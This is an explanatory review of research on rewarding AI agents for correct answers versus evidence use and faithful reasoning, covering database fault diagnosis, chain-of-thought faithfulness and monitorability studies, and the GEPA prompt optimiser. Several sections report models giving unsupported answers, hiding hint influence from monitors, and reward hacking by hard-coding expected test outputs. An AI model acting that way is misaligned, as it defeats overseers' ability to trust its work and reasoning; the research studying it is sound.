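A correctness-only reward can improve an agent's use of evidence. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) trained an agent to find faults in databases and measured how often it named the right fault without inspecting enough evidence for it. On one type of fault, training that rewarded only correct answers cut that rate from 62% to 29%. Adding a reward for evidence lowered it to 21%.

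### A known cause and a known evidence path

In a data pipeline, raw data passes through a series of tables before reaching a report or dashboard. When a figure on the dashboard is wrong, the mistake may be several tables upstream. DataTrace, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests whether an agent can find the mistake.

To make a task, Kwok and colleagues usually take a working pipeline, break one object in it, rerun it and record what goes wrong. They know the root cause because they planted it. A program uses the pipeline's code to find the links between this cause and the symptom, and the objects along those links form the accepted evidence path. The agent starts with only the symptom. It can inspect tables, run queries, read logs and trace which tables feed which, and then it submits the faulty object and the type of fault.

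In one task, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no test fails. The fault is in the exchange-rate table, where a shifted date makes the pipeline use the previous day's rates. Those rates convert payments into dollars, the payments add up to revenue, and the revenue table feeds the dashboard. The accepted path therefore has three objects: the exchange rates, the payments and the revenue table.

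Two agents both name the exchange-rate table. One inspects the rates and the payments and traces the links between tables, which covers the whole path. The other reads only the dashboard figure and the build log, which covers one object of the three, and then guesses. An outcome-only reward would give both agents full credit. DataTrace separates them with a second score:

evidence recall = inspected objects on the accepted path / all objects on the accepted path

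The first agent's recall is 1 and the second's is 1/3. A correct diagnosis counts as supported if its recall is at least 0.5, and the unsupported rate is the share of correct diagnoses that miss this threshold. This rate excludes wrong diagnoses, so it is not comparable with the medical agent's fabrication rate, which covered the claims in every answer.

### Correct diagnoses without enough evidence

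Kwok and colleagues tested seven commercial models on 64 tasks, with two attempts at each.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Unsupported rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 14.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5 | 16.0 |

Accuracy varied more than threefold, while the unsupported rate stayed between 14.8% and 23.1% and had no clear relationship with accuracy. The unsupported rates are too uncertain to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, runs from 0 to 26.3%.

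All 75 of these models' unsupported diagnoses concerned faults that raised an error or failed a test. When a fault silently changed a figure, as in the exchange-rate task, all 105 correct diagnoses had enough evidence.

Renamed columns offer the easiest shortcut. If someone renames a column and a later step still uses the old name, the pipeline stops with an error that names the missing column. An agent can infer the cause from that message without opening the table where the change happened. In a pilot study, GPT-5 diagnosed every renamed column correctly, but 92% of its diagnoses were unsupported.

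To test how much the messages helped, Kwok and colleagues hid the logs from GPT-5 mini and described the symptom only in general terms. Unsupported correct diagnoses fell from 15% of attempts to none, and accuracy fell from 35% to 10%. Each condition had only 20 attempts, but the result suggests that some of the correct answers came from the messages. An engineer might reasonably accept such a message as evidence, but DataTrace requires more because the message shows where the pipeline stopped, not where the fault began.

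Agents that diagnose faults in cloud software show a similar gap. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports that on the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark, 76.0% of agents identified a correct faulty service, but only 61.5% followed a verified path from the fault to the symptom.

### Learning from fixed examples or from new attempts

Kwok and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, in three ways. Two were offline, meaning the training data was fixed in advance. SFT trained the model to imitate example investigations that followed the accepted path. Reward-weighted training also used saved examples, but gave more influence to those with higher rewards.

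The third method, GRPO, is on-policy: the model learns from attempts that it has just made itself. It made 12 attempts at each training task and received this reward:

R = correct × (w₁ + w₂ × evidence recall) − w₃ × false lead

"Correct" is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. "False lead" is 1 if the agent blames a decoy that the researchers planted, and the three weights are constants. Evidence therefore earned credit only when the diagnosis was right. After two rounds of GRPO, Kwok and colleagues compared all the versions on a shared batch of about 500 attempts.

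| Version | Accuracy (%) | Unsupported rate (%) | Correct but unsupported, as a share of all attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.2 | 16.3 | 4.8 |
| Offline SFT | 17.1 | 52.1 | 20.0 |
| Offline reward-weighted training | 22.7 | 46.5 | 10.5 |
| GRPO with evidence reward | 36.7 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

The SFT row contains an error. Correct but unsupported diagnoses cannot make up 20.0% of attempts if only 17.1% of attempts were correct.

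Another experiment measured the effect of SFT more reliably. On about 180 test attempts, SFT raised accuracy from 22.8% to 34.1%, but it also raised the unsupported rate from 9.8% to 39.3%. The share of attempts that were both correct and supported barely changed, from 20.6% to 20.7%, so almost all the additional correct diagnoses were unsupported.

This happened even though the examples showed how to inspect the evidence and rule out the false leads. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the model learned to answer decisively and avoid decoys without learning to trace the evidence for a new fault. They next tried offline preference training, which showed the model pairs of investigations with the same correct diagnosis and trained it to prefer the one that inspected the path. The unsupported rate was 42.9% afterwards, not significantly different from 39.3%.

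GRPO with the evidence reward improved both dimensions. The unsupported rate fell by 10.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 17.9). Both dimensions also improved on renamed columns in two pipelines that the model had not trained on. The unsupported rate fell from 71.9% to 37.5% in a retail pipeline and from 76.5% to 60.8% in a warehouse pipeline, while accuracy rose to nearly 100% in both.

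### What correctness alone achieved

This GRPO result has an obvious weakness because the reward increases with evidence recall, which is also used to calculate the unsupported rate. The agent could have improved its score by opening more objects, whether or not they helped. Kwok and colleagues therefore removed every evidence term from the reward, trained the agent on correctness alone, and reported the result for renamed columns.

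| Version | Unsupported rate (%) | Average evidence recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.2 | 42.6 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 29.2 | 58.9 |
| GRPO, correctness and evidence | 20.8 | 62.5 |

The correctness reward alone produced about 80% of the total fall in the unsupported rate. It gave no credit for opening extra objects, so the agent had no incentive to inflate its recall. In the medical result, by contrast, an outcome-only reward nearly doubled the fabrication rate.

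Kwok and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals for this comparison, but the percentages limit how small the samples could be. If each rate comes from a simple count, the smallest samples that fit are 23 unsupported out of 37 correct diagnoses for the base model, 7 out of 24 with the correctness-only reward, and 5 out of 24 with the evidence reward. With samples that small, the two rewards would differ by only two diagnoses, far too few to show that the evidence reward added anything.

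The evidence for a fall from the base model is stronger. Even with those minimum samples, a rough 95% interval for the fall runs from 9 to 57 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats repeated attempts at a task as independent and ignores differences between training runs.

The unsupported rate for renamed columns before training also varied between tests in the same paper. It was 62.2% here, but about 37% and about 51% in other tests. The tasks and settings differed, but a fall from 37% to 29% would be much less impressive.

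The choice of training tasks may have helped too. For the main GRPO runs, Kwok and colleagues selected tasks on which the model often gave correct but unsupported diagnoses. In a trial of this selection, 12 of 36 groups of attempts contained both supported and unsupported correct diagnoses, compared with none of the 36 when they selected tasks by difficulty. If the correctness-only run used the same tasks, evidence still influenced its training through the choice of tasks, even though the reward did not depend on it.

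### Why evidence could improve without a reward

Kwok and colleagues suggest that when an agent explores for itself, it reaches the right answer more often if its investigation follows the evidence. If so, a correctness-only reward favours such investigations, by the covariance formula given earlier.

To check this explanation, we would need to know how accurate the agent was before training when it inspected enough evidence and when it didn't. Kwok and colleagues do not report these two accuracies for renamed columns, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

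Renamed columns are a difficult case for the explanation, because the error message makes guessing unusually effective. GPT-5 was right every time even though it inspected little. A correctness-only reward would have almost no errors to penalise in such a model.

A weaker model may gain more from investigating further. In the pilot, 60% of GPT-4o mini's wrong diagnoses under the standard set-up named an object partway between the cause and the symptom. The model had started to trace the fault upstream but stopped, typically about one step short of the cause. If the Qwen model made the same mistake, inspecting one more table would often have corrected its diagnosis, and a correctness-only reward would have reinforced the extra inspection.

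Training can also reinforce proper investigation only if the agent already does it some of the time. Qwen2.5-14B, an older and smaller model, could diagnose renamed columns but almost never inspected enough evidence. Two rounds of GRPO left its overall unsupported rate practically unchanged (27.6% before, 26.3% after), even though the reward included evidence.

Another possible reason for the contrast with SFT is that on-policy training changes a model less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the original model, while SFT can move far from it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that, in those experiments, the source of the data accounted for the whole difference and pushing the model away from bad attempts had no discernible effect.

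In the main comparison, about 84% of the base model's correct diagnoses already had enough evidence, so a method that changes the model less would tend to preserve its use of evidence. This could explain why GRPO did less damage than SFT, but not why it improved on the base model. The training methods also differed in their data and rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy learning. A cleaner test would compare correctness-only GRPO with SFT on the model's own correct attempts, using the same tasks for both.

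On-policy training is not sufficient by itself, since Chen and colleagues also used GRPO to train the medical agent. The medical agent could often answer from memory, but the database agent can't locate a planted fault by remembering earlier databases, because the fault can be in a different table each time. The database agent could still use error messages as a shortcut, but only for some faults, and the messages don't always point to the source.

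Results from other retrieval agents fall between these two cases. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions using a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. They measured evidence coverage, the share of an answer's supporting facts that the agent retrieved.

| Training | Coverage, WikiWebQuestions (%) | Coverage, GTSQA (%) |
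|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.6 | 49.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO without the coverage reward | 72.9 | 51.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO with the coverage reward | 78.3 | 58.6 |

Without the coverage reward, coverage rose by about 2 points on each benchmark. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the runs varied by about half a point, so the rise is probably real but small. The remaining reward also gave credit for valid actions and for retrieving the answer itself from the graph, so this is not a pure test of outcome-only training.

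In *EG-GRPO* (2026), ordinary GRPO made a search agent more accurate, but the agent used tools much less and its evidence coverage did not rise consistently. Coverage rose steadily when the agent received step-by-step credit for finding evidence. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) also gave credit to searches that found new evidence. Their agent retrieved more of the evidence than it did with outcome-only training, and its average F1 score for answers rose from 51.3 to 54.3. Correctness-only training has raised the use of evidence in some agents and lowered it in others, while directly rewarding agents for finding evidence has improved it more reliably.

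### Six rounds of training

Kwok and colleagues also ran a longer loop, in which the training tasks changed as the agent improved. Before each round, a generator selected tasks on which the current agent tended to give unsupported diagnoses. This loop rewarded evidence even when the diagnosis was wrong. The table shows averages over three runs, with the variation between runs after the ± sign.

| Round | Accuracy (%) | Unsupported rate (%) |
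|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 89.6 | 50.7 ± 11.3 |
| 2 | 97.2 | 18.5 ± 11.2 |
| 3 | 98.6 | 48.2 ± 23.8 |
| 4 | 97.9 | 34.7 ± 2.3 |
| 5 | 98.6 | 30.2 ± 7.9 |
| 6 | 99.3 | 32.8 ± 16.6 |

The unsupported rate was lowest in round 2, rose almost to its starting level in round 3 and then settled at about a third. Accuracy stayed above 97% from round 2 onwards, without similar swings. A developer choosing the most accurate version would pick round 6, which was 2.1 points more accurate than round 2 but had an unsupported rate 14.3 points higher. With only three runs and so much variation, though, the differences between the later rounds may be due to chance.

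A variant of the loop added a rule that kept a new version only if that version's rating improved. The rating counted a diagnosis as a win only when it was both correct and supported. Across three runs, the average unsupported rate fell from 32.8% to 11.3%. It fell sharply in two runs and barely changed in the third, which had started at 15.8%.

The large improvements came from tasks chosen because they invited shortcuts. Gains were much smaller on the 64 tasks used for the seven commercial models. The Qwen3-30B agent got only 5 of 128 attempts right both before and after the loop, although the number with enough evidence rose from two to four. Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger model, went from 75 correct diagnoses to 77, of which ten were unsupported both times.

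### Inspecting evidence and relying on it

DataTrace accepts only one evidence path per task, so it can mark a sound investigation as unsupported if the agent took another route. Kwok and colleagues reconstructed the 64 tasks and looked for the shortest routes from a symptom to its cause. In seven tasks, an agent that followed one of these routes could cover less than half of the accepted path.

The results also depend heavily on the 0.5 threshold. Across 20,026 saved attempts, 41.1% of correct diagnoses were unsupported at that threshold, compared with 32.5% at 0.4 and 69.7% at 0.6. The ranking of fault types by unsupported rate changed much less, so the measure is better for comparing fault types than for estimating how many diagnoses deserve trust.

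Even full recall shows only that the agent opened the right objects. To test whether a diagnosis depended on them, Kwok and colleagues ran a small experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Whenever the agent first opened an object on the accepted path, they replaced its contents with a notice that access was restricted. Only two of the 17 diagnoses that had been correct and supported under normal conditions changed, and none of the three unsupported ones did.

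The agent may have found the same information elsewhere, since the experiment did not hide every alternative source. It may also have settled on its diagnosis before looking at the evidence, which would be post-rationalisation. Kwok and colleagues did not rerun the attempts with nothing hidden, so even the two changes could be ordinary variation between runs. They also did not run this experiment on the agents trained with GRPO. Correctness-only training led the database agent to inspect more of the evidence, but it remains untested whether its diagnoses came to depend more on that evidence.

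## Models whose written reasoning stops supporting their answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can fail to support the answer, much as a citation can fail to support a claim. When researchers rewarded only correct answers, the reasoning became less faithful in some models and easier to monitor in others. Adding a reward for faithful reasoning helped in two studies, made both accuracy and faithfulness worse in a third, and had no clear effect in a fourth.

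One question in *GRACE*, a benchmark by Pham, Le and Luu (2026), asks for the main international airport in the city where Daniel Majstorovic's football team has its headquarters. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. One step of its reasoning relied on Bromma being a district of Stockholm. This is true, but none of the passages the model received mentions it, so a reader with only those passages couldn't check the step.

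Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for at least four properties of reasoning, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The source text supports each step | A judge model compares the steps with the text |
| The reasoning leads to the stated answer | A judge model compares the reasoning's conclusion with the answer |
| The answer depends on the reasoning | Researchers cut, corrupt or replace the reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
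| The reasoning discloses what influenced the answer | Researchers add a hint to the question and, if the answer changes, look for the hint in the reasoning |

The first property resembles citation support, and the third resembles citation faithfulness. A model can have one without the other. For example, its reasoning may accurately describe how it reached a conclusion that contradicts the document.

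### Steps that the source text does not support

The questions in GRACE come from two multi-hop sets about Wikipedia passages and two sets of logic questions from exams. Among the test examples with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Pham and colleagues chose test examples on which judge models disagreed, so the share could differ in ordinary outputs.

They also trained three sizes of Qwen3 using GRPO. The task-only reward was the word overlap (F1) between the model's answer and the reference. The combined reward added the share of reasoning steps that a separate 4-billion-parameter checker labelled faithful. Both rewards subtracted a point for a badly formatted output. In the table, two judge models score the faithfulness of the steps from 0 to 100.

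| Model and reward | Logic F1 | Multi-hop F1 | Faithfulness (Qwen judge) | Faithfulness (Gemma judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B, task only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B, combined | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B, untrained | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B, task only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B, combined | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
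| 8B, untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B, task only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B, combined | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Task-only training more than doubled the 1.7B model's multi-hop score, but both judges rated its reasoning less faithful. Faithfulness fell less in the 8B model and rose slightly in the 4B model, so the loss doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger.

Faithfulness fell more in the models that improved more at the tasks. Averaged over the two kinds of question, the 1.7B model gained 12.1 points, the 8B model 5.4 and the 4B model 2.7. Faithfulness fell most in the 1.7B model, less in the 8B model and not at all in the 4B model. Three models are too few to establish a link, and the results have no error margins, so changes of a point or two may be due to chance.

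The combined reward produced the best result in every column at every size. It has no gate like the medical agent's, so a wrong answer whose steps are all faithful gets the same reward as a perfect answer with no faithful steps. Adding the two terms may have worked here because Pham and colleagues selected questions that a model can answer from the supplied text alone, so reading the text more carefully improves both the steps and the answer.

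The step reward may also have helped models keep learning under GRPO. For the 4B model, answer scores rose together under the two rewards for about 400 training steps. They then levelled off under the task-only reward but rose another one or two points under the combined reward. Pham and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn from the quality of its reasoning steps after it had stopped learning from the answer scores.

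The size of the faithfulness gain is uncertain because the checker was not independent of the models that scored the results. The checker was trained on labels that at least two of three judge models agreed on. One of those judges, Qwen3.5-27B, also scored the final models, and the other scorer belongs to the same Gemma family as another of the judges. Some of the gain could reflect shared biases. This problem does not affect the decline under the task-only reward, because that training did not use the checker.

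A model could also raise its share of faithful steps by adding safe steps that only restate the text. If three of four steps are faithful, the score is 0.75, and adding two safe steps would raise it to 0.83. The judges' scores are also averages over steps, so the same padding would raise them.

### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

A model's reasoning can also point to one answer while the model gives another. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studies this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Zhao, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using GRPO, mainly on questions about counting and the positions of objects. A correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in that format earned 0.1.

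A judge model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. The reward did not penalise answers that contradicted the reasoning. As training continued, accuracy rose but consistency generally fell, even on questions with no misleading text.

Zhao and colleagues then rewarded a correct answer only if the reasoning agreed with it. Consistency then stayed close to accuracy, and performance on ordinary questions generally improved. A Qwen3 model judged consistency for both the reward and the evaluation, so training may have partly fitted that judge's biases. However, on the outputs of existing models, Qwen3-32B and judges from two other families all gave the same verdict in 89% to 94% of cases.

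The gate failed when Zhao and colleagues combined it with training against misleading text. In that training, 40% of the counting and position questions came with an added caption or opening line of reasoning, and the added text was correct half the time. This training alone taught the model to resist wrong captions, although consistency still declined. With the gate added, training became unstable and the model's outputs often collapsed into copied text.

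In one example, a caption misidentified the carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates as celery sticks. The model trained without the gate wrote its own description of the picture and answered correctly. The model trained with the gate copied the caption as its entire reasoning and answered celery sticks.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that correct captions taught the model to copy. Copying a correct caption gives a right answer and reasoning that agrees with it, so it easily earns full credit. A model that examines the picture instead can lose credit by misreading it or contradicting itself.

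Users don't always need a model's reasoning to be consistent with its answer. Zhao and colleagues had five existing open models continue from planted wrong reasoning. The models that still answered correctly most often were also the most inconsistent, because they gave the right answer without correcting the reasoning. This helps someone who reads only the answer, but someone who checks the reasoning finds an argument for the wrong answer.

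### Two rewards that undercut each other

GRACE's combined reward improved both of its dimensions, but adding two rewards together can also make both dimensions worse. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this while developing REMUL, which rewards reasoning that other models can follow (*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*).

In REMUL, a "speaker" model reasons about a question and answers it. The reasoning is cut off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three "listener" models continue from each cut and give their own answers. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

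Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with several rewards and measured how often its reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and scored how strongly the answers responded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over four reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hints acknowledged (%) | Sensitivity to mistakes |
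|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.697 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.739 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.680 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.697 |
| Acknowledging hints only | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.672 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.728 |

Rewarding listener agreement improved faithfulness but lowered accuracy, and rewarding correctness did the opposite. After training on the sum of the two rewards, Qwen3-14B was less accurate than before and acknowledged fewer hints. During this training, its listener agreement rose slowly and its correctness stagnated. Phi-4 also became less accurate and acknowledged fewer hints, but both figures fell by less than a point.

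Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict. The weighting in the combined reward may partly explain why training favoured agreement over correctness. The speaker can earn up to nine points for agreement, one for each of three listeners at each of three cuts, but only three for a correct answer. A correct answer that listeners reach four times out of nine therefore scores 7, while a wrong answer that they reach eight times scores 8. GRPO would then reinforce the wrong answer. A larger weight on correctness might have given a different result.

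Training on listener agreement increased the amount of reasoning the model needed before it could answer correctly. A speaker could also win agreement by stating its answer in the first few lines, but that would have reduced the amount needed, so the results don't suggest that this happened.

REMUL avoids the conflict by training the two dimensions separately. It first uses GRPO to reward only listener agreement. It then uses supervised fine-tuning to teach correct answers, through a small set of additional weights that it later merges into the model. This second stage computes loss only on the words of the final answer, so it doesn't train the model to write any particular reasoning.

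The second stage raised accuracy from 48.1% to 53.0%, while the share of hints acknowledged fell by only 1.5 points. The model's sensitivity to mistakes in its reasoning also barely fell, which suggests that this stage did not teach it to give the right answer regardless of its reasoning. The evidence for the accuracy gain over the untrained model is uneven. One of the four benchmarks has only 120 questions, and REMUL answered just two or three more of them correctly. On the largest, with 3,259 questions, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 35.7%.

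Directly rewarding models for acknowledging hints had the largest effect on that measure, but it lowered accuracy and made answers less sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning. Training that improves one measure of faithfulness can therefore worsen another. Sivakumaran and colleagues also found that using one randomly chosen listener instead of three reduced accuracy on two benchmarks to below that of the untrained model.

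### A reward for the wrong kind of dependence

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded a model when its decision depended on its reasoning. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of the decision points. The reward was:

R = C × (1 + 0.3 × D)

C is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. D is 1 if the model decides differently when its reasoning stops partway, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision earns 1.3 if it depends on the full reasoning and 1 if it doesn't.

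Mendi and Bent trained three models with each reward, changing only the random seed. They measured the result by comparing two ways of disrupting the reasoning. In the untrained model, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points estimates how much the content of the first half contributed, apart from the effect of having some text there.

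| Reward | Contribution of content (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.6 |
| Correctness only | 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 |
| Correctness and dependence | 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 |

All six trained models scored below the untrained one. Runs with the correctness reward differed by up to 18 points, while the averages for the two rewards differed by less than 6. With only one run per reward, a researcher could have concluded that the dependence reward helped greatly (11.0 against −7.0) or that it hurt (6.3 against 11.0). Zhao and colleagues likewise found that random seeds sometimes mattered more than the choice of training data.

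The reward failed to improve faithfulness partly because it had no filler control. Without any reasoning, the untrained model spoke at almost every opportunity. Cutting the reasoning short pushes the model towards that default, whatever the reasoning's content. If the model correctly stays silent after its full reasoning but speaks after half of it, it gets the bonus even when the content had little influence. Khan and Bhuyan's planting test needed a control for a similar reason. A better reward would count only changes caused by losing the content, but Mendi and Bent have not tested one.

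A separate problem, identical rewards within a group, may explain why neither reward clearly improved the decisions themselves. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group stay silent when the model should speak, they all earn zero, and the model learns nothing from its mistake. In the original runs, all eight attempts earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a related difficulty in training models to discuss their reward. In early experiments, nearly all the reasoning discussed the reward, in high-scoring and low-scoring attempts alike, so the scores provided no signal for reinforcing it.

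Mendi and Bent tried to fix this by sampling more varied attempts, doubling the group size and training for longer. Attempts within a group then received identical rewards in only about 3 of every 16 groups, but the decisions still didn't improve. Identical rewards therefore don't fully explain the problem, unless the groups that still had them contained most of the mistakes the model needed to correct.

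Supervised fine-tuning improved the model's decisions when it answered directly but made them worse when it reasoned first. Mendi and Bent trained the model to output its decision directly and scored it on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to speaking and silence. Without reasoning, its score rose from 0.096 to 0.620. This was the best result, but the model gave no explanation that anyone could check. When the same model reasoned first, its score fell from 0.536 before training to 0.367 after.

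### When rewarding correct answers is enough

Rewarding correct answers can also make a model's reasoning more informative, even when informativeness isn't rewarded. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used GRPO to train two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers and formatting. They then added hints to test questions and asked another language model, the monitor, to detect the hints' influence from the reasoning.

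Their monitorability score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.6, and one that flags everything scores zero. The table shows the average change for the two models.

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
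| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in monitorability came early, and its size depended on the training data. Instructions with requirements that a program can check helped most, whether used alone or in a mixture. Science training lowered the 4B model's monitorability slightly on science questions and much more on code. The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each uses the best result from the first 300 steps, which random variation can inflate.

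The models' task scores rose in most of the training runs, but they correlated only weakly with monitorability, and the sign of the correlation varied with the model and the subject. In the 4B model, for instance, the correlation was negative for mathematics and positive for code.

The gains also don't show that the answers depended more on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to less varied outputs and greater attention to the prompt. A model that attends more to its prompt may be more likely to mention a hint in it, which helps the monitor even if the rest of the reasoning has no more influence on the answer than before.

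Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found that disclosure got worse under a correctness-only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. As training went on, when the model followed a hint, its reasoning became less likely to disclose it. In Xiong and colleagues' study, mathematics training also reduced monitorability, but only after the early gain. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned to write long reasoning before this training, and the study's score also counted false alarms.

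In another experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with hints that gave the right answer 75% of the time. The model could therefore earn a high reward by copying the hint. With ordinary training, it increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them.

Jia and colleagues changed how the reward updates the weights, rather than adding a term to the reward. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the text of the reasoning contributes directly to the update. The model's calculations and reward stay the same, but training can no longer directly strengthen how the model processes the question or the final answer, which favours changes that work through the reasoning.

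In the arithmetic experiment, CoT Gradient made the model mention hints more often and answer more accurately when the hints were wrong. Mentions alone are weak evidence, because any reasoning that arrives at the suggested number will contain it. Jia and colleagues therefore altered the hint in either the question or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. The hint in the question had more influence after ordinary training, but with CoT Gradient the hint in the reasoning had at least as much influence as the one in the question.

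Models trained with CoT Gradient were as accurate as ordinarily trained models on the mathematics problems without hints. They followed wrong hints about as often, but their rate of explicit disclosure stayed stable instead of falling.

CoT Gradient made cheating easier to see but did not prevent it. Jia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair faulty programs, rewarding it for passing tests it could see. The model learned to write tables of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. With or without CoT Gradient, it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its reasoning often revealed the tables after training with CoT Gradient, but almost never after ordinary training.

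## Prompt optimisers told about one goal or two

A reflective prompt optimiser uses text as well as scores, so a developer can give it written instructions to improve both citations and answers. In a clinical study, adding a second goal to the score usually improved performance on that goal but reduced accuracy somewhat. The effect of the instruction's wording is less clear.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

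As Agrawal and colleagues describe it, GEPA starts with a pool that holds one version of the system, and it has a fixed budget of test runs. Each round has five steps:

1. GEPA picks a version from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training examples.
2. An evaluator scores each output and can add comments, such as an error message or a list of missing documents.
3. A language model reads the current prompt, the records of the runs, the scores and the comments. It tries to identify what in the prompt led to the failures, then writes a new prompt.
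4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it unless the score improves.
5. A prompt that passes joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average validation score.

On HotpotQA, the model uses one of the prompts to write a second search query after a first search. This prompt began as a single line asking for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA added an explanation that the first search often covers only one of the things the question asks about. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the system's score from 42.3 to 62.3 after about 6,900 test runs, while GRPO reached only 43.3 after 24,000.

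The comments in step 2 strongly affect what the optimiser can fix. *GEPA in depth*, a guide from the programming framework DSPy, which includes GEPA, explains that these comments go into the optimiser's prompt word for word. If the evaluator returns only a number, the optimiser gets a generic caption with the score. By default, the batch given to the optimiser also leaves out examples with a perfect score.

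That default can hide problems in a dimension that the score omits. In the Berlin example, an evaluator that checks only the answer gives full marks to the output that cites the nightlife page. The optimiser then never receives the bad citation, even if the evaluator commented on it. A developer can prevent this by turning off the filter or including citation support in the score.

Step 4 creates a similar problem. If the score counts only correct answers, GEPA discards a new prompt that fixes every citation in the batch without changing any answer, because the total stays the same.

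### Frontiers over examples and over objectives

GEPA doesn't always pick the version with the best average in step 1, because refining the same version again and again can leave the search stuck. It picks from a Pareto frontier instead. In the original algorithm, this frontier runs over validation examples, not over objectives. Suppose the pool has three versions and the validation set has four questions:

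| Version | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Version A leads on questions 1 to 3, and version B leads on question 4. Version C ties with A on two questions but never beats it, so GEPA won't pick C. GEPA picks A three times as often as B because A leads on three times as many questions.

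Across four benchmarks, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while always refining the version with the best average raised it to 54.9. But if the scores measure only whether answers are correct, the frontier keeps prompts that solve different questions and won't keep a prompt just because its citations are better.

Current versions of GEPA can also include objectives in the frontier, provided that the evaluator returns a separate score for each. GEPA's *Candidate Selection Strategies* page lists four settings:

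| Setting | GEPA keeps the best versions for |
|---|---|
| Instance | Each validation example |
| Objective | Each objective, such as accuracy or support |
| Hybrid | Each example and each objective |
| Cartesian | Each combination of an example and an objective |

GEPA's original interface defaults to the instance setting, and a newer one for optimising any kind of text defaults to the hybrid setting.

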